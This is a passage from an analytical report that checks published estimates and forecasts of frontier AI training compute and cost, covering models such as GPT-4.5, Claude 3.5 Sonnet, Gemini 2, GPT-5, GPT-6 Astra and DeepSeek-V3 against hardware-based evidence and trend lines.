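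OpenAI's prices also cast doubt on the low figure. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Yet Epoch AI's imputed figures put GPT-4.5's training compute at only 1.7 times GPT-4o's. Although price is a poor measure of size, a model that costs ten to fifteen times as much to use probably has far more active parameters. A large model can use little compute if it is trained on less text, but OpenAI wrote that it had scaled up the data as well.

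The evidence that the GPT-4.5 estimate was 4x too low is moderately strong. Epoch AI produced both figures, but it based them on different facts, so comparing them is a real test of the estimate. However, the cluster's link to GPT-4.5 is Epoch AI's inference, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The 4.1x error is large, but Epoch AI had warned of errors this size. When it tested imputation on open models, it found a 90% interval for the error of 1.1x to 5.0x.

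Other methods did worse. The LifeArchitect.ai estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Mertens and colleagues used in their regression, is 15 times the hardware midpoint. A run of that size would need 2.8 billion chip-hours at 40% utilization, seven times what 100,000 H100s could supply in 165 days.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

At 40% utilization, the imputed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take about 25 million H100-hours, or $50 million at $2 an hour. Prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour give a range of $38 million to $76 million. This is consistent with Amodei's figure of "a few $10M's".

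The estimate passes this check only loosely. If "a few" means two to five, the cost was $20 million to $50 million, which would buy 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $2 an hour and 40% utilization. The imputed figure is at the top of that range, so it could be anywhere from exact to 2.5x too high. If Anthropic paid $3 an hour, $50 million would buy only 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate would be at least 1.5x too high. Epoch AI itself seems to lean lower, since it later described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a model of around 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP when reasoning about Claude 4.

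Amodei's remark does rule out large errors. If the run had cost ten times the estimate, the figure would be about $500 million, and if it had cost a tenth, about $5 million, neither of which is "a few $10M's". Amodei was in a position to know the cost first-hand, but he had a reason to keep the number low, because a low cost for Claude supported his argument that DeepSeek's costs were less remarkable than they looked.

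He also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet "mid-sized" and denied rumors that Anthropic had used a larger or more expensive model in training it. If he is right, Anthropic did not distill it from a bigger model, which removes one of the main reasons an imputed figure might be too high.

The estimate is probably independent of the remark. Epoch AI attributes the number to benchmark scores, though it quotes Amodei beside it. When the essay came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had not seen these details anywhere before. Epoch AI could still have been more willing to keep a figure that agreed with Amodei. The estimate appears to have been right to within a factor of about 2.5, but the evidence is too vague to show whether it was closer than that.

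### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The main disclosure about Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from Anthropic's correction of a newsletter post. In February 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that the model belonged to a new generation of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which he called "Gen3". Anthropic then contacted him to say that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Mollick updated the post, and Willison (2025) reproduced his note on March 2.

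Mollick's first version was itself an after-release estimate, and it was wrong. He noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had benchmark results similar to those of Grok 3, which xAI had trained on a far larger cluster. Inferring Claude's compute from that similarity would have produced an estimate several times too high. Mollick also thought that OpenAI's o3, then unreleased, seemed to be a Gen3 model. By contrast, Epoch AI later named Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 as leading models that had used less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. Both are reasoning models, and benchmark scores are a particularly unreliable guide to the training compute of such models.

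Epoch AI derived its own figure of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from that same message, so it doesn't count as a successful estimate. A real test would require an estimate made before the message or based on something else, such as Anthropic's chip supply.

The message is still useful for scoring other people's guesses. It sets a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, and it shows that Anthropic released a leading model in early 2025 that cost about as much to train as the one it had released eight months earlier.

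### Claude 4

Epoch AI based its speculative figures for Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) on comparisons with other models. It supposed that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because Opus 4 is larger than Sonnet 4, Epoch AI was almost sure that it had used more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and put the probable range at 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It added that Opus 4 could be comparable with other "next-generation" models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

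That comparison is less helpful than it appears. In the same list, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, a sevenfold difference. The figure for Opus 4 is close to their geometric midpoint of 1.7 × 10²⁶. If GPT-4.5 used 2.6 × 10²⁶, the midpoint doubles to 3.5 × 10²⁶, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range for Opus 4. An error in the imputed figure for GPT-4.5 can therefore affect the estimate for Opus 4, which was not itself imputed.

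Anthropic has not published a compute or cost figure for either model, so both estimates remain unscored. Anthropic told Mollick that models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be "much bigger", which fits a large increase for Opus 4. But it did not name the models or say how much bigger they would be, and a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fit that description about as well as one of 4 × 10²⁶.

### Gemini 2

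Epoch AI gave only a probable lower limit of 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had plenty of chips.

An analyst on an online forum estimated Gemini 2.0's training compute at 6 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 60 times Epoch AI's lower limit, by assuming that Google had used two or three of its largest clusters. The analyst started from Google's announcement about Trillium, the sixth generation of its AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Lohmeyer (2024), in *Announcing the general availability of Trillium, our sixth-generation TPU*, wrote that Google had used Trillium to train Gemini 2.0 and had deployed more than 100,000 of the chips on a single network.

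The arithmetic behind the high estimate is sound. A Trillium chip can perform up to about 918 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization, 100,000 chips would perform 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so two or three clusters of that size would perform about 6 to 9 × 10²⁶.

But Lohmeyer did not say whether Google had used all those chips for Gemini, or how long it had used any of them. In one of the far smaller scaling tests in the same announcement, Google pre-trained a model the size of GPT-3 on 6,144 Trillium chips. A Gemini run on that many chips would perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, about a fiftieth of the forum analyst's upper figure. Lohmeyer's description of the hardware is compatible with both figures.

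#### Which chips did Google use?

Google's later publications cast some doubt on Trillium's role. In its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's Gemini Team wrote that "this model family" was the first Google had trained on the TPU v5p, an older chip. The team included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite in the family along with the 2.5 models, but did not list Gemini 2.0 Pro. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) left Trillium out of their history of Google's training machines, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, noting that the chip "is focussed on inference".

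These accounts may all be true. Google could have trained some Gemini 2.0 models on Trillium and others on v5p, or used different chips for pre-training and post-training. The Gemini Team may also have been describing only the hardware used for the 2.5 models. Google has not published which chips it used for Gemini 2.0 Pro's main training run, so an estimate that depends on 100,000-chip Trillium clusters is uncertain.

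The v5p disclosure is more useful for Gemini 2.5. The team trained across "multiple" pods of 8,960 linked chips each, in several data centers. Jouppi and colleagues give a pod's peak speed as 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, a pod performs about 1.4 × 10²³ operations a day, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 90 days.

"Multiple" means at least two, and two pods would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about five weeks, or under six after allowing for the time the team reported losing to failures and repeated steps. A frontier training run usually lasts longer than that, so Epoch AI's judgment that Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 10²⁵ is very likely correct. The claim was already safe, since the threshold is only half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

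Reaching 6 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 47 to 70 v5p pods, or 420,000 to 630,000 chips. The Gemini Team did not give the number of pods but reported that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. This suggests a very large number of chips, but estimating how many would require Google's failure rate per chip. The highest figures seem unlikely for a v5p run, and anything from about 2 × 10²⁵ to a few times 10²⁶ FLOP remains possible.

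Google has therefore not disclosed enough to choose between the two positions on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI's lower limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is probably right, and the forum figure of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be too, since it is above that limit.

Imputation would also have been risky for the Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and below, because the Gemini Team trained them by distillation.

### Why the estimate for Claude came closer

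Two scored models are too few to establish a pattern. The average error on open models was 2.2x, so one fairly good estimate and one that was off by a factor of four could be chance. But there were also reasons to expect a less accurate estimate for GPT-4.5.

The clearest difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 is scale. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was the largest model in Epoch AI's test of the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's imputed compute is almost the same, so Epoch AI had data for that part of the curve. GPT-4.5 probably used about seven times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. To estimate it correctly, Epoch AI would have had to extend each curve well past its last reliable point.

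That much extra compute also raises some benchmark scores more than others. In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 71.4% to 53.6% on GPQA, but only by 85.1% to 81.5% on MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. Using Mertens and colleagues' slope for MMLU-Pro as a rough conversion, the GPQA gain corresponds to about nine times more compute and the MMMLU gain to about two times, although the true slopes for these benchmarks will differ. A median over many benchmarks will be too low if most of them behave like MMMLU.

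The choice of reference models may have mattered even more. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fitted a line relating scores to training compute for eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It used the line to predict GPT-4.5's scores, assuming OpenAI had trained it with 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the essay's figure for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored as well as predicted or better. Using the same line to estimate compute from GPT-4.5's scores would therefore give at least 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is almost exactly the hardware midpoint.

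Epoch AI, by contrast, had excluded reference models less efficient than Llama 3, which lowered its estimates. That seems to have worked for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4.5 may have been only about as efficient as Llama 3, in which case the exclusion would explain most of the fourfold error. This explanation is tentative because the essay took the tenfold increase as given, used its own set of benchmarks, and had to extrapolate as far beyond Llama 3.1 405B as Epoch AI did.

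Release dates don't explain why the estimate for GPT-4.5 was too low, because a late release normally makes an imputed figure too high. The usual correction would take off seven months of progress at 3x a year, which would cut the estimate to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and widen the error to almost 8x. Part of the reason is that GPT-4.5 was older than its February 2025 release suggests. If Epoch AI's dates are right, OpenAI finished the run in September 2024, two months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was from the same period, since Amodei dated its training to 9 to 12 months before his January 2025 essay. Both models were trained close in time to the reference models, but only Claude was also close to them in scale.

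Differences in training method are another possible cause. OpenAI announced GPT-4.5 as a test of larger-scale pre-training, and one of its staff said in the video that for some kinds of data the company was now limited mainly by data rather than compute. When good text runs short, extra compute adds less to a model's scores. Heavier post-training, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for good answers), can have the opposite effect. If the reference models benefited more from post-training than GPT-4.5 did, its scores would make it look smaller than it was.

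Imputation could also underestimate the training compute of models designed to be cheaper to run. A developer can lower running costs by training a smaller model on more text than would be ideal for training alone, but reaching the same score then takes more compute. That might apply to GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as so expensive to run that it was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers.

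The error matters most when measuring growth from one model generation to the next. On the imputed figures, GPT-4.5 used 1.8 times as much compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three times as much as GPT-4. With the hardware midpoint, those ratios rise to about 7 and 12. A forecaster who relied on the imputed figures in early 2025 would have concluded that the largest training runs had almost stopped growing.

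## Did training runs grow as fast as the trend lines said?

The cost of the largest training runs kept rising in early 2025, at about the pace Cottier and colleagues had projected the year before. Their projection was within a factor of 1.6 of the best cost estimates for GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. Training compute grew more slowly than its own trend line, and by late 2026 the largest publicly known runs were several times below it, although companies now disclose so little that a larger run could have gone unnoticed.

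### The cost projection

Cottier and colleagues started with a database of 796 notable AI models, some open and some closed. They narrowed it to 276 models that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute, then chose the 41 whose training runs were among the ten largest at the time of release. Where they could, they took the chip type, number of chips and training time from the developer's publication.

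They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of amortized cost against release date. The slope was 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Individual models scattered widely around the line, which explained 58% of the variation. Starting it at GPT-4 gives

cost = $40 million × 2.4^t

where t is the number of years since March 2023. At the start of 2027, t is 3.8 and the cost is $1.1 billion, which they rounded to about $1 billion. The ends of the interval give $560 million and $2.3 billion.

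The trend's starting level therefore came from a closed model, though open models helped determine its slope. The slope also depends on whether one includes models trained on Google's TPUs. Google doesn't sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew 3.0x a year, and the billion-dollar run would arrive in February 2026. The exact choice of models mattered less. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary of the work, used 45 models and also found growth of 2.4x a year.

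Cost estimates for two later models provide a check on the trend line. GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million at cloud prices, an estimate based on the size of its cluster and the length of its run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million to train. Epoch AI got the same cost from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour as from depreciation and electricity.

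The agreement between those two methods makes the comparison harder. Cloud costs in the 2024 study averaged about twice the amortized costs, which suggests halving the figure for GPT-4.5, but that may be too much if the two costs were equal for Grok 4. The table below therefore makes the comparison on both bases, which is safer. Its cloud line assumes that GPT-4 cost $80 million, twice its amortized cost, and uses the growth of 2.5x a year that Cottier and colleagues found for cloud prices.

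| Model | Basis | Trend line | Later estimate | Error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Amortized | $220 million | About $195 million | 1.1x too high |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Cloud | $480 million | About $390 million | 1.2x too high |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Amortized | $305 million | $490 million | 1.6x too low |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Cloud | $670 million | $490 million | 1.4x too high |

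These errors are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. If cluster size, duration and price vary independently, the 80% range for GPT-4.5's cloud cost runs from about $205 million to $750 million. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 figures largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

The largest error, 1.6x, may partly reflect a change of method. The 2024 study reduced the value of chips based on their age at the start of a run, so a two-year-old chip counted at about 52% of its purchase price. Epoch AI doesn't describe a markdown for Grok 4. The H100 had been on the market since late 2022, and a two-year markdown would reduce the cost to about $275 million, close to the trend line.

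Researchers at Epoch AI worked on the projection and also produced both later estimates. This overlap is less of a concern than it might be, because the later estimates rely on facts about clusters that did not exist when the team fitted the trend line. The evidence that the projection was accurate up to mid-2025 is moderately strong.

### Growth in compute

Compute can grow faster than cost because hardware gets cheaper. In a mid-2026 summary, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

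At 4x to 5x a year, training compute would have grown from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to between 3.2 × 10²⁶ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ by the release of GPT-4.5. The hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is a little lower, at 2.6 × 10²⁶. xAI's Grok 3, released the same month, was just below the 5x line at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Five months later, Grok 4 was close to the 4x line at about 5 × 10²⁶. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest known run grew 3.9x a year.

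The two Grok figures are uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from autumn 2025, mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls them dubious and notes other estimates closer to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's numbers for Grok 4 are also slightly hard to reconcile. Getting 5 × 10²⁶ operations from 246 million H100-hours requires 57% of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, well above what Meta achieved for Llama 3.1 405B. Some use of faster 8-bit arithmetic could explain the difference. At 40% utilization in 16-bit, the same chip-hours would give 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

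The match with the trend also doesn't test whether the trend can predict growth, because the 2025 models were already out when Epoch AI published that rate. Models from 2026 are a better test.

The trend also describes only the largest training run at any time, which may not be the one that produced the best model. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Over the same two and a half years, growth of 5x a year would have multiplied the largest run by 56. Using the trend to estimate the compute of a leading model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have produced an error of more than a factor of ten.

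#### Llama 4 Behemoth

The open models that forecasters had used as a yardstick fell behind as well. In April 2025 Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model of its Llama 4 series. It gave the model 288 billion active parameters and the training data as more than 30 trillion tokens, so the compute rule gives

6 × (2.88 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Behemoth's estimated compute is only 1.4 times that of Llama 3.1 405B, from nine months earlier. At 4x to 5x a year, it should have been about three times as much. Epoch AI counted Behemoth among the models that had passed three times GPT-4's compute. The rule gives about two and a half times, but "more than 30 trillion tokens" could mean 36 trillion, which would raise the estimate to about three times. Epoch AI judged that Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from competing companies.

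A forecaster who projected the training compute of closed models from that of Meta's largest model would have expected runs of around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in spring 2025. GPT-4.5 had probably used five times that, and Grok 3 perhaps nine times.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than expected

Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to match OpenAI's usual hundredfold increase in training compute between whole-numbered GPT models, though 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁷. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI argued the following month that it had used less compute than GPT-4.5.

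One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. If those were H100s running at 40% utilization, the run would take almost five months. You estimated that a full hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have taken about 800,000 H100s running for months, more than OpenAI had. The company also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

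The hundredfold pattern could not have lasted at its old pace. A hundredfold increase every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which You called unrealistic. Over three years, it requires growth of 4.6x a year, close to what Epoch AI measured for the largest runs. A forecast based on the calendar was therefore safer than one based on the number in a model's name, though both failed. Growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 also gives 10²⁷ FLOP for August 2025.

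#### Cheaper gains from post-training

Epoch AI's main explanation is how OpenAI divided its compute between pre-training and post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

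Epoch AI illustrates this with a run that costs $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. Tripling the pre-training would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add $4 million for a gain at least as large. The new techniques also made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, which would cut the total from $202 million to about $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold reduction in pre-training a rough estimate because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

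These techniques let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply them to GPT-4.5 itself because that would have taken too long. Post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and special training data that takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, but Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

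#### How good is the evidence?

The claim that GPT-5 used less compute is an outside estimate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), outsiders generally guess that OpenAI built GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on the same pre-trained base model, but nobody has confirmed it.

If GPT-5 was built on GPT-4o, it is fairly safe to conclude that it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o an 80% range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumes that post-training added between 1% and 30% to the base model's compute in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. The top of both ranges gives a total of 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the midpoint of the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-5's post-training would have had to use at least four times as much compute as its base model to match GPT-4.5.

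Epoch AI acknowledges that if OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, one could argue for including that model's compute too. If only the final run is counted, the hundredfold pattern overestimated GPT-5's training compute by at least a factor of four, and by a factor of 15 or more if GPT-5 used no more than 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### GPT-6 and the record in 2026

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. Post-training was cheap to scale only because it was a small part of the total. On one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase it tenfold every four months, so post-training that started at 1% of the total would match pre-training in eight months. Once the two are equal, tripling post-training doubles the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.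 It said the prediction could be wrong mainly if good pre-training data or tasks for reinforcement learning ran short.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and that 400,000 more GPUs were coming (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). He did not say what the additional chips were for or when they would start running (박, 2026, *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*).

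One of these chips can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilization,

100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 10²⁰ operations per second

The cluster would take 30 days to pass the estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 53 days to pass the top of that estimate's 80% range, 4.6 × 10²⁶. A 90-day run would use 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Utilization could have been much lower than these figures assume, because in reinforcement learning the model generates long answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. Even at 15% utilization, a 90-day run would use 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

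So the prediction was probably right. The evidence is independent of Epoch AI's reasoning and comes from Nvidia, which supplied the chips and should know how many there were, though it benefits from making its customers' clusters sound large. The evidence is weaker because Huang did not say how long the run lasted, and some of the chips may have been used for experiments or other stages of development.

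Before the release, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* reported unconfirmed leaks that GPT-6 had 10 trillion parameters, more than five times the usual guess for GPT-4. Even if that is correct, the leaks didn't include the number of active parameters or the amount of training text, so we can't calculate training compute from them.

#### Claude Mythos

The training compute figures for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, are guesses. One analyst on an online forum assumed that the run used 300 megawatts of Anthropic's computing capacity, enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Three months of 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization would then give 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, the same assumptions give about half as much. Another analyst first guessed 10²⁷ FLOP from Anthropic's total compute and later lowered this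 to perhaps 5 × 10²⁶.

Both calculations show what Anthropic could have afforded, but neither uses any disclosed fact about the Mythos run. If the 10²⁷ figure is right, You's forecast was too cautious when he told Transformer that no new pre-training run of that size would come before 2027.

#### Where the trends stand

In the table below, the trend range extends GPT-4's compute at 4x to 5x a year to each model's release or announcement.

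| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Status of the figure | Trend range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Estimated from xAI's statements | 3.0–4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Estimated from hardware | 3.2–4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Calculated from disclosed size and data | 3.7–5.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimated from xAI's statements | 5.2–8.8 × 10²⁶ |
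| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below GPT-4.5 | Estimated | 0.6–1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | 0.5–1.3 × 10²⁷ | Guessed | 1.5–2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 8 × 10²⁶ if the run took 90 days | Chips disclosed by Nvidia, the rest assumed | 2.6–5.6 × 10²⁷ |

Up to mid-2025 the largest runs were on or just below the trend. The illustrative figure for GPT-6 is between a seventh and a third of the trend value for September 2026. A longer run, or one mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, could close about half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run, though larger ones may have gone undisclosed because xAI talked about its clusters more freely than its rivals did. Still, the evidence suggests a slowdown, and Epoch AI's broader expectation that compute would return to its earlier growth has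 little support so far.

The slowdown also affects the billion-dollar projection. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database, using amortized costs in 2023 dollars. By July 2026, the record had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to around $400 million. The trend line from Cottier and colleagues had reached $740 million by then, 1.8 times the recorded figure. The true record could be higher than $400 million, because the database has cost estimates for only some models.

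GPT-6's training run could settle the question, but too little is known about it to tell. At an assumed $3 to $4 per chip-hour, 90 days on 100,000 chips would cost $650 million to $860 million at cloud prices, and the amortized cost could be anywhere from half of that to nearly all of it. At $4, a run of three and a half months would pass $1 billion in cloud cost. The projection was for the start of 2027, so it remains open in December 2026, but the public record suggests it will prove somewhat early.

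A lack of money probably did not limit the growth of training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in total compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, both faster than the 2.4x that Cottier and colleagues projected for single runs.

### AI 2027, *Situational Awareness* and Amodei

Forecasts that did not start from open models had a mixed record. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the most specific one. In its account of late 2025, OpenBrain, a fictional leading company, has a public model, Agent-0, trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. New data centers would then let the company train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP.

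The largest training run Epoch AI knew of at the end of 2025 was Grok 4, so AI 2027's compute figure for Agent-0 was about 2x too high. If OpenAI is the better match for OpenBrain, the figure should be compared with GPT-4.5, and it was almost 4x too high. The forecast may have been only four months early, if the higher guesses for Claude Mythos's training compute are right.

The AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion when it graded its own forecasts in early 2026. It found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the largest training run as the possible exception. Its best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, but it said it was extremely uncertain. A company's total compute can grow on schedule while its largest run does not, and this seems to be roughly what happened at OpenAI.

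*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from October 2025, was more favorable. It called the Agent-0 prediction increasingly plausible because an unreleased OpenAI reasoning model had solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, but acknowledged that the model might have used less than 10²⁷ FLOP. A contest result is poor evidence of training compute, especially for a reasoning model. Most of the critics in the comments disputed the review's claims about benchmarks and did not address the compute figure.

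A run of 10²⁸ FLOP still looks distant. If OpenAI combined the 100,000 chips behind GPT-6 with all 400,000 that Huang mentioned, the run would take more than seven months in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the more modest forecast that training compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2x, with better algorithms adding as much again. Starting from GPT-4, that rate gives 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for February 2025, 3.0 × 10²⁶ for July 2025 and 1.2 × 10²⁷ for September 2026. GPT-4.5 was 1.3x above that line and Grok 4 was 1.7x above it, while a 90-day run for GPT-6 would be 1.5x below it. On these estimates, Aschenbrenner's rate has fit the largest runs since GPT-4 better than either 5x a year or the AI 2027 forecast.

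Reviewers on another forum also graded his pace as on track in 2026. They relied on a 2025 audit that had found individual models within half an order of magnitude of the trend, above or below. This test is lenient because it allows a tenfold range. In July 2025, a training run of anywhere from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP would have passed.

Amodei's forecast was less accurate than the trend lines, even though he ran one of the companies training these models. In April 2024 he expected a single run to cost close to $1 billion that year. The largest known run from 2024 is GPT-4.5, at about $390 million in cloud cost, so his forecast was roughly 2.5x too high. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean amortized cost, which would make the error about 5x.

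## Did DeepSeek's low training cost foretell cheaper closed models?

DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run was an accurate sign that any given level of AI performance would keep getting cheaper, but a poor guide to what closed developers would spend on their best models. The cost of the most expensive known training run rose in the first half of 2025, and companies bought more chips. OpenAI's GPT-5 was cheaper to train than GPT-4.5, but probably for reasons that had little to do with DeepSeek.

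### What the $5.6 million covered

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek listed the chip-hours for each stage of training and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
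| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's low training cost is the cloud cost of its final training run. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

The number of hours is plausible. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The compute rule therefore gives

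6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

To do that in 2.664 million hours, each chip would have to run at about 35% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 17% of its peak in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Neither rate is unusual. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with general scaling formulas and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Such checks have to assume that the reported amount of training data is correct because, as Amodei pointed out, outsiders can verify the size of an open model but not how many tokens its developer used.

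DeepSeek wrote that the total excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. *How DeepSeek Did It* lists salaries, data collection and labeling, and failed runs as further omissions. DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 reasoning series to generate some of V3's post-training data, and the 5,000 hours of post-training don't include training that model.

The omitted costs were probably much larger than the cost of the run itself. heise online's *DeepSeek*, which drew on an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded that $5.6 million was probably a small part of the total. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. That would be about 24 times the 2,048 it used for V3.

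#### Cheap compared with what?

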